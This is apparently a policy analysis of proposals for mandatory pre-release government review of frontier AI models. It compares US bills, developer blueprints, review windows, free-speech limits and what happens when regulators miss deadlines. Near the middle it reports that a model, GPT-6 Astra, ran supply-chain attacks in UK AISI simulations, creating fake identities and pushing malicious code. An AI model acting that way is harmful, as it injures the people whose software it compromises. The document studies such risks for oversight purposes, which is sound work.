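CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was meanwhile losing its independence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an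 eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

### Whether the review is voluntary in practice

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Next Web argued that secret thresholds and a 30-day preview create a barrier that companies cannot publicly challenge. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If every large developer allows for that time, the voluntary review will work much like a statutory waiting period.

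The administration denies that it is regulating models. King & Spalding quotes a White House post that rejected AI model oversight as "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", which helps explain the suspicion of regulation. But the signed order rules out mandatory approval, and nothing in it makes it unlawful to release a model without the review.

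The review is therefore not formally a licence. The stronger argument for calling it one is that the government has other powers it can use against a company that refuses. Commerce's directive against Anthropic relied on export law, which the order left intact, and any developer deciding whether to submit its next model will remember it. The directive was not a punishment for refusing this review, because the framework did not exist until August. Its effect on other companies is unclear. It could encourage them to get officials' informal agreement before a launch, or make them reluctant to hand over test results that might provoke another directive.

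Critics also fear political favouritism. Because officials help to choose the trusted partners, The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* warned that the administration could influence which firms get early access to the most capable models. A bank with early access can find weaknesses in its systems before its rivals can. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". That dispute gives companies a reason to worry about how officials might use the review, though it does not prove that the June directive was retaliation.

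Secrecy makes these fears hard to check. The government has good reason to classify the cyber test itself, because its details could help hackers or let developers train their models to get a particular result. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, criticised the framework as a "hidden, black-boxed" evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected to the secrecy for nearly the opposite reason, saying in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

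The review may also be too voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review period was too short to identify the risks. The best evidence of how voluntary the review is would come from a developer releasing a covered model without submitting it. If the government did nothing, Thierer's charge would look much weaker, but the review would have the gap the Congressional Research Service described.

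## Proposals of 2026 for a mandatory review window

A US developer can still skip the voluntary review and release a frontier model at any time. Several proposals of 2026 would take away that choice, though none had become law as of December. The American AI Security Act, a House bill, comes closest to notify-and-wait because it would set a fixed review period, let the government impose conditions, and let the developer proceed if the government misses the deadline. A Senate bill from Mark Warner and a blueprint from OpenAI would require a review but give the reviewer no power to stop a model. Anthropic's two proposals would let the government stop a model but set no fixed waiting period.

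| Proposal | Trigger | Review period | Reviewer | Stop power | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (House, November) | First release of a covered model, or deployment after a substantial change | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | NSA | Yes, the developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may deploy |
| Secure AI Development Act (Senate, July) | Putting a model with dangerous capabilities on the market | 21 days | NSA | No, guidance is voluntary | Not addressed, but the developer can apparently release |
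| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Public release of one of the most capable models | A limit set by Congress, with no figure suggested | CAISI | No | The developer may deploy |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Deployment by a large developer | No fixed period | Independent evaluators, then a government agency | Yes, by agency order or through a court | The developer may deploy |
| Anthropic's draft bill (reported in November) | A near-term risk of very large harm | No fixed period reported | Registered evaluators, then the Commerce Department | Yes, through a federal judge | The model stays available unless a judge halts it |

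### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The classified test under the June executive order covers only cyberattack capabilities.

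A developer that submitted a model on 1 March would normally have its answer by 31 March. The NSA could extend the review once, to 30 April, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If on 20 April the NSA recommended a filter to stop the model from helping with attacks on power stations, the developer would generally have to add it before deploying the model. If the NSA had not finished the required review by the end of 30 April, the developer could deploy the model.

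The NSA's recommendations are binding on the developer. A filter is easy to add and to check. But if the NSA recommends making the model itself worse at writing malicious code, the developer may have to retrain it and repeat its safety tests, which could take longer than the review did. A recommendation that the developer has no technical way to carry out would amount to a refusal.

The bill also requires a review when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. A developer that made four such modifications a year, each with a full 60-day review, would have a version under review for 240 days of the year. The definition of "substantial" could therefore affect developers as much as the length of the review period.

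In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer accepted that responsible companies would work with the government, as Anthropic had after announcing its Mythos model, but argued that the country could not trust every developer to do the same. In November he added that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He has a good point about clearances, because a tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work. But the NSA could also run short of capacity, and under his bill a developer could release its model if the review was unfinished.

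### Warner's 21 days of NSA access

Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a shorter wait in July. His bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The developer would hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then offer guidance on security threats, but the developer would not have to follow it.

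The bill does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished testing after 21 days, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The penalty clause applies only to a failure to give access on time, so a developer that gave the NSA access on 1 March could apparently release the model on 22 March, whether or not the agency had replied.

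A developer that broke the access rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. The bill gives the NSA no deadline for issuing the guidance, so a developer that handed over its model late could continue to be fined daily until the agency issued it.

The developer would first get seven days to avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but not an open model that others have already downloaded.

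A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to test whether a model's capabilities are dangerous enough for the bill to cover it. Officials from the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies would sit on the board with outside experts, including some from AI companies. The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days to create the board, which would have to meet and adopt bylaws by day 120. The provision on NSA access has no start date of its own, so developers could have to give the agency access before the board had decided which models the bill covers.

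The three-week wait in Warner's bill could be useful even without a power to block release. The bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, test an unreleased model against their own systems in a secure setting and start fixing any flaws it found. Three weeks is a short time to arrange access, run the tests and repair the software, but operators currently have no guaranteed time.

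### OpenAI's blueprint and the missed deadline

OpenAI's blueprint, dated 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. This requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes to a model or its safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

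Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could "deploy without penalty".

OpenAI gives several reasons for this design. It does not want reviews to discourage iterative deployment, in which a company releases a series of versions and learns from how people use them. It also thinks a new institution should take on duties gradually, and that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". In her commentary on the blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes that the design keeps a "single government censor" from standing between a company and its release, which she considers a legitimate aim.

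Her main criticism is that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI could finish only three evaluations before the deadline, the other two models could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Their developers would also not have to publish CAISI's findings, because those findings would be unfinished.

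Khan suggests that Congress either fund CAISI in line with the number of evaluations or change what happens when it misses a deadline. The delay could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, the last two developers would wait somewhat longer while CAISI caught up, but they would still know the date by which they could launch.

OpenAI's condition that CAISI be ready before the duty begins addresses part of this criticism. But CAISI could later lose staff or receive more models than it expected. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Even with that funding, she expects the main difficulty to be paying for scarce experts and secure computers.

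Khan also doubts that publicity and liability are enough for the worst risks. A developer that ignored a warning might be embarrassed and later pay damages, but neither would undo a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could release a model the day after CAISI advised against it, which is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's own principle that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must determine the safeguards.

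The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers some reason to help CAISI finish its review. A developer that launched after CAISI missed its deadline could sell to the public, but might have to wait for an evaluation before selling to the government.

### Anthropic's framework

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026) recommended rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research and development. Khan compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and has a commercial interest in their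 details.

The framework has no fixed review period. A developer would test each covered model for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. It would publish the results when it deployed a significantly more capable model, and issue a wider risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review that report.

A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

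- The developer had not published the required documents or completed the evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or was too close to the developer.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek a fine or bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Because the developer publishes its results when it deploys the model, the agency might learn of a danger only on release day. It would then have to restrict a product people were already using, or punish the developer by delaying its next one.

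The rule on evaluators' time could still delay some releases. A developer that gave its evaluator three days with a complicated model would risk a ban on its next deployment, so it would probably allow more time. But the framework does not specify how many days are enough.

Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. Congress could require the agency to go to court. In cases of imminent danger, the agency could impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse if a court did not uphold them. Congress could also forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it has a serious drawback. If government testers found a danger that a qualified evaluator had missed, the agency would have no grounds to stop the model.

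### Anthropic's draft bill

By November, Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. The law firm Baker Botts describes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Only Commerce could then try to stop the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The government also has to go to court to block a merger, but merging companies must first wait for a fixed period.

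The Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The department could not block a model over a cyberattack expected to cause $400 million in damage and no injuries, however likely the attack was.

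The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's law, which uses them to define the risks that developers must manage and report. Persuading a judge to halt a product takes much firmer evidence than requiring a company to write a report. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. Commerce could still argue that a future risk met the test, but it would have no past case of that size to show the judge.

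The draft is narrower than the June framework, under which a developer that failed to publish its documents could be banned from further deployments. The draft reserves blocking for severe risks and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, since Commerce's export directive forced it to switch off two models in June. Under the draft, Commerce would presumably have needed a judge to shut the models down directly, though a court might not treat an export restriction as a suspension.

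Free-market critics distrust Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused the company of spreading fear to capture its regulators and of harming start-ups. The framework's size thresholds weaken the complaint about start-ups, because a young company would usually fall below them. Anthropic's motives are still open to question, because a large developer can benefit from rules that suit its own way of working. People who want stronger regulation have reason to worry that the draft is too weak, because it would leave a dangerous model on sale while Commerce gathered evidence for a judge.

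### Other bills and proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mainly on private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Commerce Department would license organisations to assess the largest developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessors would examine whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

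An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This would give assessors a reason to put warnings in writing, even though much of their work would probably come from developers.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including computation used for later reinforcement learning. Commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. Anthropic's framework warns that dangerous models may need less computation over time. If that happened, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

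The AI Kill Switch Act would address models that prove dangerous after release. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a leading developer to shut down or slow a model, and developers would have to build the technical means to do so. These powers could complement a review before release, because some dangers appear only when many people use a model.

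Others have proposed waits about as long as those in the table. A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board provided for 45 days of access to a model, but opponents blocked it on 29 September. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a review of up to 30 days. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with the companies.

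### Free speech and prior restraint

A developer could challenge a mandatory wait as a prior restraint, a government rule that stops speech before it happens. US courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed afterwards. The challenge would depend first on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

Courts have protected some computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The full court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

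Model weights are a harder case than source code, because programmers can read code but nobody can read billions of weights as an explanation of anything. The government could also rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but ruled that the order was permissible because it was aimed at what the program did. A review of whether a model can break into computers is similarly aimed at what the model can do. A rule against models that explain how to make a weapon looks more like a restriction on information.

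If a court treated the wait as censorship, the government would need strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films before cinemas showed them. It held that a censor must either approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court, where the censor has the burden of proof. The court must also decide quickly.

The American AI Security Act sets a fixed period and lets the developer proceed if the government is late, which would help its defence under these requirements. But it would generally make the developer follow the NSA's recommendations without the NSA first having to persuade a judge. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* better because Commerce would have to bring the case. Warner's bill and OpenAI's blueprint would restrain the developer only by making it wait.

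Even a wait of 60 days could be too long. In 1971, the Supreme Court allowed customs officers 14 days to start court proceedings after seizing imported photographs. A frontier model takes much longer to examine than a photograph, so a court might accept a longer period. The Court also held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permit rules do not need the *Freedman* procedures if they do not depend on the content of speech. The government would therefore try to show that it was reviewing what a model could do rather than the ideas it expressed.

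### Vague standards

The Constitution also requires that a law imposing penalties give people fair notice of what it covers. Warner's bill is vulnerable to challenge on this ground because it applies to a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing serious risks. A skilled team might be able to modify a fairly ordinary model to meet that test. The developer would have to predict what other people could do with its model, and could face daily fines if it guessed wrong.

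The Risk Board's tests could make the definition clearer. The Supreme Court accepted in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that business regulations can be less precise than laws affecting speech, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means. Warner's bill includes a way to contest registration in a public list of models, but King & Spalding notes that it has no process for resolving disputes over test results. The bill also does not explain how a company would take part in a classified review of its own model.

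A compute threshold would reduce this problem, since a developer can count the computation it uses. But it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Congress could use computation to decide who must submit a model and capability tests to decide whether the government may impose conditions.

### Prospects in the next Congress

All of these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's package was unlikely to pass in its existing form before then, but expected some of the issues to carry over.

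The midterm elections improved the bills' chances of a hearing, because Democrats will control the next Congress and both Gottheimer and Warner are Democrats. On 17 November Gottheimer named national security and critical infrastructure as areas where Congress could act early. His bill has a Republican co-sponsor, but the House referred it to two committees, and opponents could delay it in either.

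President Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. His June order expressly avoided mandatory approval of models, so he would probably object more to the NSA's binding recommendations than to a short waiting period that gave the government no power to stop a release. King & Spalding thinks the administration could nevertheless itself impose some form of review before launch.

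The most likely compromise may be a mandatory federal review in exchange for overriding state rules. OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state rules on the same risks, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. A developer facing separate requirements in California, New York and Illinois might accept that exchange. Anthropic's June framework made it conditional on federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed.

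Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI had the methods and staff to replace them. Developers would then face neither the state rules nor a working federal review. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until federal reviews had begun.

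## How long the window should be and what should happen when the regulator is late

The 2026 bills would give reviewers 21 to 60 days with a frontier model. Older regimes allow from ten days to six months, and firms often wait much longer than the statutory period.

| Regime | Nominal period | Actual time | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical notices, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days, up to 180 with extensions | Usually the full 90 days, longer if the firm agreed to a pause | Firm may start |
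| US chemical notices since 2016 | 90 days, up to 180 with extensions | The EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022 | Firm must wait |
| 510(k) devices since 1990 | 90 days | Often longer, because questions stop the clock | Firm must wait |
| Large US mergers | 30 days, plus 30 after the companies answer a second request | Months for the 2% of deals that drew a second request in fiscal 2025 | Companies may merge |
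| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | Longer for the 9% that the FDA put on hold in fiscal 2013 | Sponsor may start |
| EU class 2 laboratory work at new premises | 45 days | Longer if the authority asks questions | Laboratory may start |
| EU class 3 and 4 laboratory work | 45 or 90 days | Longer if the authority asks questions or is late | Laboratory must wait |
| Fast computers, 1998 | 10 days | 10 days for the 89% of sales that drew no objection | Exporter may ship |
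| AI chips since 2023 | 25 days | No known figures | Exporter apparently must wait |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Not in force | Developer may deploy |

If firms may proceed when the regulator hasn't responded by the deadline, most firms' waits end automatically, so short waits are poor evidence of good reviews. When firms must instead wait for approval, the delay depends on how fast officials work and can be long, as the EPA's backlog shows.

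### How long a useful review takes

There is no agreed figure for how long it takes to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous. The 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice come closest, but outside testers have had much less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

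Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model work through a long task, or repeat a test that failed. With more time, evaluators can do all three and are more likely to find a hidden capability. This judgement is based on experience and does not include a detection rate for a one-week or four-week review.

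A window of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so a reviewer who spent 20 of them testing would have at most two left for everything else, including setting up secure access, interpreting the results and agreeing conditions with the developer. The 21 days in Senator Warner's bill contain only 15 weekdays. The American AI Security Act would allow at least 42 weekdays with its extension, which looks much more realistic for a model with new capabilities.

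Interpreting test results also takes time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to disclose how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. It notes that teams had only hours or days before some past releases.

Better access can make up for some lost time. A public version of a model may refuse dangerous requests that it is able to answer, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for a reliable estimate. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers can also share what they already know. OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Developers can provide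 such a statement quickly, and evaluators can learn from it whether they have missed something the developer found.

A window that is long enough today may soon be too short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found weaknesses in every system it has examined, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. If the first took one expert one day, the second would take 40 days, or four days for a team of ten. Computing budgets also matter, because low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, as AISI warned in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

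Longer testing delays the launch and can also waste evaluators' work. Developers often keep changing a model until its launch, so evaluators may spend 20 days on a version that nobody will use. A law could require the developer to stop making significant changes when it files, or to give reviewers a few days with the final version.

AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell when a developer learned of a test result. AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that day, included some of the institute's evaluations. On 29 September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects. The public learned of this result 26 days after release,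 but OpenAI may have known much earlier.

### Who would do the reviews

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and its budget has not risen for three years.

CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That suggests it could handle a modest number of notices, though the total doesn't show how long each evaluation took. Transformer points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Secrecy may partly explain the difference, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

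More money would help, but perhaps not quickly. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, shares Khan's concern that the experts it needs are hard to hire. CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that one director lost the job within days in April and his replacement resigned after a few months.

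Reviewers could do some of their work before the window opens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, and proposes giving assessors that access. A reviewer who already understood a developer's security and testing could spend more of the 30 days on the new model.

Several governments may also want to test the same model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If two governments each took 30 days, one after the other, the developer would wait 60 days. Parallel or joint testing would avoid the extra wait, but the US government would have to allow it.

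### The pace of release

Developers now overtake each other every couple of months. GPT-4 led for about a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

A 30-day wait takes up more than half of those seven weeks, and a 60-day wait is longer than the whole period. But if every developer waits 30 days, all launches move back equally and the leaders stay in the same order. A developer loses out when its review takes 60 days and a rival's takes 30, or when the rival is in a country with no wait. A predictable window may therefore matter more to competition than a short one.

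Users would also get new models later. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 30-day delay would keep the public a little over one point behind. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about eight points.

The delay can also give defenders time to repair software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. Other tools may have contributed to the rise, but it suggests that defenders could need more time than reviewers.

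### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose developers file 20 notices a year and two of the projects are dangerous. The regulator has enough staff to review 12 notices in time, and its reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous projects they review. It stops every dangerous project they catch and never stops a harmless one.

Under passive clearance with random selection, the reviewers examine 12 of the 20 notices, or 60%. On average:

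- They examine 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 dangerous projects and catch 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- They miss the other 0.24.
- They never examine 0.8 dangerous projects, which go ahead when the window closes.
- In total, 0.24 + 0.8 = 1.04 dangerous projects proceed each year, and nobody waits beyond the deadline.

Under affirmative clearance, the eight unexamined projects cannot start, so the regulator lets through only the 0.24 dangerous projects that its reviewers still miss in the first year. The eight delayed projects include, on average, 7.2 harmless ones. If nothing changes, the queue grows by eight a year and after three years reaches 24 projects, or two years' work. A frontier model at the back of the queue would then be obsolete before anyone looked at it, and its developer would probably have withdrawn it.

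Now suppose the regulator screens all the notices first, and this puts 90% of the dangerous projects among the 12 it reviews. The reviewers examine 1.8 dangerous projects, catch 1.44 and miss 0.36. Another 0.2 go unexamined, so passive clearance lets through 0.56, about half as many as with random selection.

The next table goes back to random selection and varies the other two numbers.

| Reviews completed in time | Dangers caught when examined | Dangerous projects let through, passive clearance | Dangerous projects let through in year one, affirmative clearance | Added to the queue each year, affirmative clearance |
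|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 1.52 | 0.12 | 14 |
| 12 | 50% | 1.40 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 12 | 80% | 1.04 | 0.24 | 8 |
| 12 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.06 | 8 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the regulator has enough staff to review every notice on time, the default for late reviews makes no difference. Affirmative clearance looks safest when the regulator completes the fewest reviews, but only because developers can't proceed without a review, so nearly all of them are blocked.

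Under passive clearance, better screening helps more than better tests in this example. Raising detection from 80% to 95% cuts the number of dangerous projects that go ahead from 1.04 to 0.86, while good screening cuts it to 0.56 with the same staff. Screening also weakens the case for a universal affirmative default. Once reviewers have picked out the worrying notices, the eight that remain contain only 0.2 dangerous projects, so holding them up would delay 39 harmless projects for every dangerous one.

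The regulator also has to choose between thorough reviews of some models and quick reviews of all of them. If it picks 12 of 20 models at random and its reviews catch 80% of the dangerous ones, it will stop 48% of all dangerous models on average (0.6 × 0.8). A quick review of all 20 would do better if it caught more than 48%. If screening puts 90% of the dangerous models among the 12, thorough reviews would stop 72% (0.9 × 0.8). This favours a brief check of every notice followed by a long review of the doubtful ones, which is roughly how US merger review works.

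In practice, reviewers would not know any of these percentages. The regulator could estimate their detection rate by giving them models with known hidden dangers, and could check its screening by fully reviewing a few notices it would otherwise have let through.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

A deadline can affect the quality of a decision as well as its timing. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge fees for reviewing new drugs, and the agency agreed to target times in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

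*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline, and that those drugs later had more safety problems. The problems included market withdrawals and label changes, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008).

The FDA disputed the data, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. Corrections to the data followed, so the original estimate of the effect's size is unreliable. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later survey of the research, still reports the link, but it summarises the study and does not replicate it.

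Even a reliable correlation would not prove that haste caused the harm. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so the ones that reach the deadline may be riskier to begin with. Drugs approved soon after the deadline also took a long time to review, so if they turned out safer than those approved just before it, deadline pressure would be the better explanation.

The study still matters for AI because the FDA's deadline was fairly gentle. No law forced the agency to meet it, and a manufacturer could not sell a drug just because the FDA was late. If officials hurried anyway, requiring affirmative clearance does not remove deadline pressure. Under passive clearance, a reviewer with doubts on day 29 also has the easy option of doing nothing, which lets the developer release the model without the reviewer signing anything.

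### Remedies for lateness

Allowing the regulator one extension works well when notices arrive in bunches. Suppose a regulator can complete one review a month, and three notices arrive in March but none in April or May. With a 30-day window, it can review one, and the other two go ahead. With one 30-day extension, it can review two. But an extension adds no staff, so it cannot help a regulator that receives 20 notices every year and can review only 12. The law should also require a written reason for the extension and set a final date, or reviewers will extend by habit.

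**Defaults that vary by risk** deal better with a lasting shortage. The EU already does this for laboratory work by hazard class. In the invented example, suppose the screened group of 12 needs affirmative clearance and the other eight do not. In a normal year the rule changes nothing, because the regulator reviews all 12 in time. If it then loses half its staff and can review only six, chosen at random from the 12, the results are:

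| Rule for late reviews | Dangerous projects let through | Projects held up |
|---|---|---|
| Silence permits everything | 1.28 | 0 |
| Silence bars only the screened group | 0.38 | 6 |
| Silence bars everything | 0.18 | 14 |

The mixed rule prevents most of the harm and holds up fewer than half as many projects as full affirmative clearance. But it depends on good screening, and developers would have a reason to make their models look ordinary. The EU Code has a similar exception. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that its model is as safe as a comparable one.

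Fees can pay for the missing staff. If reviews cost $100 million a year and developers filed 20 notices, the fee would be $5 million per notice, a small sum for a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But the regulator would then depend on perhaps ten companies for funding, and they would expect fast reviews in return. A fixed levy that the regulator keeps even if it misses its targets would reduce that pressure.

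**Conditional release** lets some people use a model while the review continues. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that chief executive Sam Altman did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said that this kind of access should not become permanent.

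The FDA has long used a form of conditional release called accelerated approval, which lets patients with serious illnesses get a drug on early evidence while the manufacturer runs further studies. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* defends the programme and reports that these studies confirmed a benefit in the vast majority of cases. But confirmation took a median of 3.2 years, and at the recent pace the lead in AI would change more than 20 times in that period. Conditions on a frontier model would need to last weeks, with a fixed date on which limited access either widens or ends.

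**Later recall** is necessary under any default, because some dangers appear only in use. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes research on the FDA arguing that withdrawing a drug does not always mean the agency made a mistake, since the harm may have been undetectable at approval. The same would be true of a model that becomes dangerous when users connect it to new tools. But recall is a poor substitute for finishing a review, because people can be hurt before it happens.

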